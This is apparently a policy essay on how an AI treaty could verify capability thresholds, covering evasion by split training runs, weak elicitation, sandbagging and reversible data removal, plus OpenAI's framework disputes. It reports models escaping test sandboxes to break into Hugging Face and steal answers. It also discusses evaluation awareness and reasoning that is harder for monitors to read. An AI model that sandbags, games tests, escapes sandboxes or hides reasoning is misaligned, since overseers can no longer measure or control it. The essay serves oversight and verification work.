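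A developer can also split a project. Suppose B's company trains Heron with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and passes it to a sister company, which adds another 8 × 10²³ and calls the result a new model. Each company stays under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the finished model was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁴. The Soviet Union tried something similar when it moved army divisions to the navy. Counting all the training in a model's ancestry would prevent this, if inspectors could trace that ancestry.

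Splitting one training run between several buildings is harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. It suggests limiting how much data can enter or leave each group of, for example, 128 chips. The connection could be fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for the constant exchange of data that joint training requires. American officials used link speed in 2022 to decide which chips to control, whereas this proposal would physically limit what the chips could do together.

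### Weak elicitation and convenient timing

Capability thresholds leave less room for these methods, but they depend on a test whose result the tested party may be able to influence. The simplest way to get a low score is to put little effort into the test. In the system card it published with GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. When a place in a public ranking was at stake, OpenAI looked for settings that were limiting its model's performance and found two. A company whose model had just tested below a treaty limit would have no reason to look for such settings.

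Weak elicitation is also hard to punish, because others can't easily tell whether a team that stopped after a week was lazy, short of money or dishonest. An agreement could specify a minimum effort, such as a number of expert hours and a compute budget. A dishonest party could still meet that minimum using approaches it expected to fail.

A party can also stay under a threshold by having a system tested before giving it more training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by giving K3 much more of the training that follows the main run, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On the company's own hacking test, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. If an agreement had set a limit of 50 percent on that test, testing only K3 would not have shown that K3.1 Pro exceeded it.

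### What tests have found about sandbagging

Sandbagging goes further than weak elicitation because the underperformance is deliberate. A developer may arrange it, or a model may do it without the developer's knowledge. Whether a model does it on its own depends partly on evaluation awareness, which means recognizing that it is being tested.

Apollo Research, one of two outside testers whose results appear in OpenAI's system card, looks for deception in AI models. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy did not fall. In 16 percent of Apollo's samples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. It often got the details wrong, and in one test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), it was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70 percent of samples.

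Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research it was given to work on. The model showed awareness of being evaluated in 3.2 percent of ordinary cases and in 9 percent of cases where sabotage was already under way when it took over. The institute found no sabotage in the ordinary cases, but said this awareness limited how far the result could be trusted.

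OpenAI's own measurements are less reassuring than Apollo's. On a set of evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more often than GPT-5.5 did. Both findings can be true, because the tests were different and OpenAI counted any reasoning about grading, not only suspicion that the model was in an alignment test.

All these figures depend on what a model writes down. Fewer mentions of a test could mean that the model notices fewer tests or that it notices them without writing so. Models also have some control over their written reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to follow a rule about how to write its reasoning, it complied in 1.3 percent of fairly long samples, up from 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. The institute thought the model could not yet reliably sustain hidden reasoning undetected.

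The evidence therefore gives no sign that this model sandbagged on its own, but a developer who wanted it to sandbag would be harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training on the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

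### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is a safety measure, but it can also be a way to pass a test. Moonshot did this openly, and under no treaty, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want models with public weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

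According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns from success and failure. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

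Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival whose weights are also public, scored 85.7 percent.

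With a limit of 85 percent on this test, the released version would be legal, while the other version and DeepSeek's model would not. But the cuts reversed only a small part of the gain from the extra training. Without them, that training raised the score by 57.2 points, from 33.3 to 90.5, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. A model can be expected to keep much of its hacking ability after such a cut, since finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

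Moonshot also had to train the stronger version to make the comparison, and may still have it. Keeping it would comply with an agreement that limited only what developers publish, but would violate one that limited what they possess. Similarly, a navy that kept 8-inch guns in a warehouse might comply with a rule about ships but not with a rule about guns.

### Telling real removal from a score that can recover

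An inspector who sees only the 81 percent can't tell how easily someone could raise it again. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the method that looked best before further training was much easier to reverse than another method. Glarou and Jaggi trained small language models and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They then trained each model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as a model that had never been restricted. They measured the amount of text this took in tokens, the short pieces of words that a language model reads.

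| Method, for models with about 1 billion weights | Increase in error on medical questions | Further training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filter medical documents out before training | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filter first, then suppress what remains after training | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filter first and suppress throughout training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

The model suppressed after training appeared to have the least knowledge, but it caught up with about a fourteenth of the text that the model suppressed throughout training needed. Undoing even the strongest method took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in the original training (about 20 per weight).

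Larger models have given similar results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights and tested it against up to 305 million tokens of further training, far more than is usually needed to undo a change made after training. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of such further training would cost about $50 if suitable data were available.

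Their own experiment used models that learn the patterns in proteins. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of those proteins and at predicting the effects of mutations in them, and larger models lost more. Training on the missing proteins restored both abilities. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring the ability to fill in hidden parts took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. That was less than half a percent of the original training compute, by a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. Restoring the mutation predictions took about a third as much.

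None of these models can hack, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is several hundred times larger than the biggest of them. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more effort for larger models, whereas in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment the effort needed to undo simple filtering hardly changed with size. Moonshot's cuts may also be easier to undo than those in the experiments, because it built K3.1 Pro on K3, which could already hack to some extent, instead of filtering the training data from the start.

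The most useful evidence for an inspector would be a plot of the score against the amount of further training. Suppose B's company removes hacking data from Heron and the score falls from 57 to 46. If $100 of training brings it back to 56, the company has mostly hidden the skill rather than removed it. If the score is still only 48 after training that cost a tenth as much as building Heron, the company has, for most purposes, removed the skill.

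Enough training will teach any capable model to hack, so the inspector needs a second curve for comparison. The inspector could get one by giving the same lessons to a similar model that never had the skill. If Heron learned much faster, it had probably kept some of the skill. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a suitable comparison model may not exist, and making one would mean training another huge model.

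### Countermeasures and their limits

Testing after further training counters weak elicitation, sandbagging and shallow removal, because the inspector no longer relies on the developer's effort or the model's cooperation. It requires access to the weights, which a company may refuse, and it leaves the inspector with a more dangerous model. The parties would also have to agree on how much training is fair. A limit based on what $100 of training can restore would have very different consequences for Heron than one based on $10 million, and the right figure depends on who the parties fear will get the weights.

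Unannounced tests make it harder to prepare a special version for the inspector or to resume training the day after a scheduled inspection. The inspector must still confirm that the tested model is the one people use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model on secure hardware that can confirm the weights are the same, but warns that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a government. Unannounced tests also don't help if the model can recognise a test from its content.

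To address that problem, OpenAI replays real conversations from an earlier model and has the new one write the final reply. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about grading in these replays. Convincing replays are harder to make for long programming jobs. When a copy of the model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. But ordinary users seldom ask for a complete cyberattack, so replays are better for measuring a model's usual behavior than the most it can do.

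Unpublished tasks prevent a developer from training on the answers and a model from looking them up. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 once escaped from its test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI keeps a private set of 60 questions on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. With so few questions, the score of a model that gets 80 percent right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The accused party cannot check that secret questions are fair. If the test runs on that party's own computers, the party may record the questions for the next test.

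When a threshold relies on several proxies, a party trying to stay under it has to lower several scores without ruining the model. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-5.6 could help a novice create a known biological threat. At least one model in the family passed the warning level on three of them. On the fourth, about mistakes in laboratory procedures, the best score was 43.5 percent, below the warning level of 54. OpenAI still treated the whole family as having the dangerous ability.

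How an agreement combines its tests matters as much as how many it has. If it banned only models that exceeded all four levels, GPT-5.6 would have been legal, and any developer could avoid the ban by lowering one score, as Nvidia did in 2022 by cutting only the link speed. If it banned models that exceeded any one level, a developer would have to keep all four scores down, but more compliant models would be wrongly flagged. Four independent tests that each wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant models would together flag about 19 percent.

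## How have disputes over AI companies' own thresholds gone?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the highest threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. The company had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself, and it decided whether its safeguards were good enough to release the model. Critics could compare what OpenAI did with what it had published, but they had no access to its unreleased models, so most of the arguments that year were about how to interpret a policy that OpenAI could rewrite at any time.

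### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous hacking ability. A model reaches a level if it meets either of two conditions. One of these conditions involves zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use |
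| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security controls |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The panel considers scores, but under the framework the rating depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets the panel discount a bad test, but it also means that an outsider who knew every score could not work out the rating. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the High threshold for hacking as "pretty vague" and the Critical one as "extremely high".

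### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguard

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new programming model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold, but could not rule it out. Treating a system as above a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below is called precautionary classification.

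OpenAI required a model to pass three hacking tests for a High rating but did not consider passing them sufficient. Every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of flaws in web applications, the two scored 90 and 87 percent, a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. There was also evidence against a High rating, as the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Caution was reasonable given these mixed results.

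The High rating also seemed to require safeguards against the model misbehaving when OpenAI's staff used it on a large scale. OpenAI monitored that use only after the fact and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard. But it argued that the requirement did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

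Both sides can cite the framework. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. However, a separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a report on these safeguards if the model also has a High capability, which fits OpenAI's reading better.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which since January 2026 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged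 violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

Even OpenAI's reading required evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. A finding in OpenAI's own system card also gives the critics some support. Testers at a US government centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

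OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities in opposite ways. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It had no robust test for autonomy either, but assumed the model fell short. OpenAI had spent months preparing the safeguards against misuse that the first assumption required, but without the second assumption it would have needed safeguards it did not yet have.

### Did the Hugging Face breach show Critical ability?

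In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), they exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a stronger research prototype that it never intended to release.

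Several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Johnston called this the plain reading of the policy. But he thought the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The breach might not count if the definition required the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

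That doubt affects only the first route to Critical. The second has no severity requirement. A model meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The breach fits this description better. OpenAI had told the models to solve a hacking test, and they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers and how to get in. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that the incident showed models could find "novel attack paths", which is close to the framework's wording.

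It was still debatable whether the targets were hardened. When California later sued OpenAI over the breach, it called the test environment "flawed and exploitable". If that is right, the escape was less impressive, so the state's argument for negligence weakens the case for a Critical rating. OpenAI had the opposite problem, because claiming that its defences had been strong made its models appear more capable.

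The attack also involved several models, but the framework rates one model at a time. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents acting together for about two and a half days. If the prototype found the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol did the routine work, only the prototype might deserve the higher rating. Neither may have been able to carry out the attack alone. A treaty that set limits for individual models would have the same difficulty with models working together.

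The breach also reopened the February argument. Models that operate independently for days seem to have long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that its models lacked it. Johnston asked where the required safeguards were. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. It might also have argued that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", which is when the framework requires protection against misbehaviour. But a model can do the same damage from a test environment as from an employee's computer.

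OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It promised to review the incident under its framework after the investigation, and it brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior. It seems never to have rated the prototype Critical, because in September it described a different model as the first to receive that rating.

OpenAI was not monitoring the prototype that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a developer uses its own forecast of a model's ability to decide how closely to monitor it, one underestimate can remove both the safeguard and the chance of noticing the mistake.

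### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

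Expert testing contributed more to that decision than benchmark scores did. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two zero-days outside the test.

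Experts then directed Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. Its browser attack could run commands on a person's computer as soon as they opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Johnston had suggested in July that the Hugging Face evidence might lack this kind of deep access.

The results left some ambiguity in the definition. A browser and an operating system are two targets, and OpenAI did not explain how many count as "many" or how it had tested "all severity levels". A company that wanted a lower rating could have used either phrase to argue for one. OpenAI chose the higher rating despite the delays and extra costs, which makes its judgement more believable. The rating may also have had some commercial value, since it advertised Astra's capabilities.

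OpenAI's models quickly overtook its framework. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company reported that their scores on practice break-ins had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. It first treated a model as High under the framework in February 2026 and confirmed a Critical one less than seven months later.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

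The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough protections. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required, although the framework's word is "halt".

On 18 August OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other projects involving Astra. It had also begun monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, which added roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra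 was Critical.

OpenAI could defend this sequence. In early August it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, and the framework does not clearly say what should happen then, though it requires extra safeguards for a model "forecasted to reach" the level. The halt was also meant to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate protections, and it was writing stricter ones that month. But a halt that the company can end by approving its own standards is a weak restraint. An outsider could not tell whether the standards had risen to match the danger or OpenAI had called them adequate in order to resume.

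In the same post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dated from 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the old definition while it was still rewriting the framework. Amending a rule when a model is about to cross it looks bad whatever the reason, but OpenAI did not loosen the threshold to avoid the rating, and the new security rules were stricter than the old ones.

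OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to allow advanced hacking work only for a small group of testers at first, then for approved defenders. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the decoy systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of cases.

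InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to the model's system card, Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning. By September few people had reason to dispute Astra's rating, but the claim that its safeguards were sufficient still depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

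### What happened to the complaint in California

The Midas Project's complaint appears to have led to no public ruling. In February the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Whether OpenAI had to protect against misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex therefore remains unresolved, as does the meaning of "in conjunction with".

An OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face led to a separate dispute over a legal threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The state agreed that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local.

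The attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the breach anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he announced a formal investigation in August and demanded documents from OpenAI in late September. On 16 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed.

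The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A nuisance claim does not depend on whether a model was High or Critical on OpenAI's scale, so the state may be able to win without proving the model's level. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for the breach without resolving the February argument.

### Anthropic's precautionary classifications

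Anthropic had made a precautionary classification nine months before OpenAI made one for hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections meant for models above its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

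Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI reached a similar result in February 2026, but through the judgement of its panel. Anthropic's rule was more predictable and left less room to treat one uncertain ability as present and another as absent. But Anthropic still decided whether its own evidence was good enough.

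Neither approach guaranteed that a company would keep a more demanding promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and critics cited the decision in November when they signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines.

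The difference probably lies in what each promise required of the company. Anthropic could provide the protections that Claude Opus 4's classification called for, so it could release the model on time. A unilateral pause could stop a company for months while its competitors continued. Companies have been willing to assume that a model had crossed a threshold when they could still sell it, but there is much less evidence of what they would do if that assumption kept the model off the market.

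### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

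No published capability threshold seems to have governed the withdrawal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's models crossed a secret threshold or officials made a judgement without one.

The Commerce Department had the authority to act against the company's wishes, which nobody had in OpenAI's case, but unlike OpenAI it had no public threshold. Its action kept the models off the market for nearly three weeks. However, other developers could not learn from it what was permitted, and foreign governments could not check whether American officials would treat American and foreign models alike.

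### What would change between states

Under a treaty, country A could challenge country B's classification of its own model, Heron. Country A would test Heron if it could get access, and otherwise rely on intelligence. The two countries might then disagree, and neither could end the argument the way OpenAI did with Astra, by announcing a decision.

B would also have more to lose from a high rating than OpenAI did. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical rating, but the rating led to delays and extra monitoring, and OpenAI decided when the delays ended. If the rating had required OpenAI to delete Astra, its lawyers would have had good reason to argue about "many" and "all severity levels". B would have the same incentive under a ban, and A might suspect B of exploiting the wording even if B was sincere.

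Precaution also works differently when a rival applies it. OpenAI accepted the burden created by its own doubts about Astra, but if A declared that it could not rule out dangerous abilities in Heron, the burden would fall on B, and A could maintain its doubts for as long as that served its interests.

B also could not clarify the rules by itself. OpenAI used the same document to announce GPT-5.3-Codex and to explain what it had meant by its framework. If B did the same on the day it released Heron, A would probably dismiss the explanation as an excuse. A and B would have to agree on such conditions before any model depended on them.

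OpenAI's framework already allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. If a treaty had a similar clause, a state could use any classification of a foreign model as an excuse to relax its own safeguards. A could rate Heron as dangerous, announce that B's safeguards were inadequate and loosen the rules for its own companies without leaving the agreement.

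The evidence that settled Astra's rating could still be useful to governments. A working attack on a browser is easier to verify than a test score, because a sceptic can run it and see whether it takes control of the computer. If A had access to Heron, it could show B an attack written by Heron, with records showing that no human had helped. But A would have to reveal a flaw that its own hackers might prefer to keep secret. Like a missile's test flight, the demonstration could prove that Heron had the ability, but no demonstration could prove that Heron lacked it.

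## Who should decide when the parties disagree?

OpenAI could end the argument over Astra by announcing a rating. Nobody would have that authority over Heron unless Countries A and B gave it to someone in their agreement. International agreements have left such decisions to the parties themselves, councils, panels of experts and courts.

| Decider | Who can block a ruling | How long it takes | What evidence it sees |
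|---|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | Nobody | As long as the party likes | Its own intelligence and whatever the accused shows it |
| Consultative commission | Any party | No limit | What the parties choose to bring |
| Agency with a voting council | A large enough group of members | Days on paper, sometimes years | Inspectors' reports and intelligence from member states |
| Technical panel | A party that withholds data | Days to months | Technical data and test results |
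| Court | A state that has not accepted its authority | Years | Written arguments and expert witnesses |

### Deciding alone or by consensus

A party that decides alone can act quickly and keep its sources secret, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty. But the accused has no way to clear itself, and other countries have little reason to believe the verdict.

A consultative commission lets the parties bargain in private. Wasil and colleagues describe the one under START, which met several times a year and held a special session whenever either side asked. Together with ordinary diplomacy, it resolved the disputes under that treaty. Its successor under New START shows the arrangement's weakness. Russia and the United States had not met there since October 2021 when Washington formally accused Russia of a violation in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty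 the next month.

Consensus works well for disputes about a treaty's wording, because the parties know best which meaning they will accept, but it works badly for disputes about facts, because the side with the weaker evidence can refuse to agree.

The new AI dialogue between the United States and China could grow into a consultative commission, but it cannot classify systems until the two governments agree on a threshold. Mistrust is another obstacle, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

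### Councils that vote

When a body decides by majority vote, no single member can block a finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 member states, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and in September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have vetoed sanctions, imposed them in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure.

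The agency can also ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, the country refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. Any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The accused must let the inspectors in, but it can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

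No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997. A government that asked for one would reveal some of what it knew, and if the inspectors found nothing, it would have helped to clear a state it still suspected. It might also face a retaliatory request. The procedure may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Panels and courts

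A technical panel can work quickly when the question is narrow. The experts who assessed Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile needed two days, because the Security Council had already set the limit and Iraq had supplied the data. A panel on Heron would need the model, the test tasks and an agreed test setup, and either country could stall it by withholding one of them.

Courts can also decide these disputes, but they are slower. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010 over whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling convention lets states kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's programme did not qualify. The judges heard expert witnesses from both sides and ruled against Japan in March 2014, by 12 votes to 4. The case shows that a court can classify an activity by its purpose, which the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody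 the power to do. But it took almost four years, in which time B's company would have replaced Heron several times. In 2015 Japan started a new whaling programme and withdrew its consent to further cases of this kind.

A and B would probably do best to divide the work. A commission could settle what "model" means, a panel could measure the score, and a council could choose the remedy. Because the panel would have no say over the remedy, A and B would have less reason to fill it with loyal experts.

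### How a draft AI treaty would handle a complaint

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a full procedure. The treaty would ban superintelligence (AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction) and limit training that might lead to it. A new agency would enforce the treaty. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would have no veto, and ten elected states.

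Suppose A believes that B trained Heron with more compute than the treaty allows. Under Article XI, A notifies B, the council and the agency's director-general. B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If A is still dissatisfied, it can ask the council to rule or to order an inspection.

*Article X* requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, after which B has 24 hours to open the site. The drafters say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the default. Under that convention an inspection happens unless 31 of 41 members object, whereas under the draft it happens only if 8 of 15 agree. B could therefore block an inspection if just eight members abstained or voted no. A and B must also both accept the inspectors, although the agency would keep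 lists of approved names to prevent delay.

While B prepares the site, officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches make sense for chips, which are bulky, but B could delete Heron's weights in seconds or send them out over a cable.

If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to air strikes. The council would try for consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The whole process could take little more than a week, although Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling.

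A would not have to wait for the council, because Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" of a violation aimed at developing superintelligence. The council reviews those actions afterwards. Another clause requires everyone to assume this aim whenever development is unauthorised and breaks the training limits. A dispute over how many operations went into Heron could therefore become a legal ground for bombing a data centre. The drafters call force a last resort and hope their deadlines are short enough for parties to wait. They also argue, correctly, that no treaty could stop a state from acting on what it considers its own security. But their treaty also asks the other parties not to retaliate, which most treaties do not do.

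The draft handles tests of AI models differently. Agency officials would run them at agency or monitored sites. They could give A a summary of the results, or more detail if the director-general approved. This would prevent a dispute over whether A's 57 or B's 46 was correct, because the agency would produce the only official score. But the draft uses these tests to decide whether its thresholds need revising, not to classify a particular model.

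### The European Union's rebuttal procedure

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure for contesting a classification. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. In the notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

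The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as test scores, the training data and the number of users. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

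A and B could adopt two of these rules. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best, and the demand for new reasons prevents that party from repeating the same complaint every month. They could not easily give a body like the Commission the final decision, because B could leave the agreement, whereas a company that wants to sell in Europe has to accept the Commission's rulings.

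### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Whoever decides needs evidence that the developer holds. In autumn 2026 two American companies began letting outsiders see some of it from the inside.

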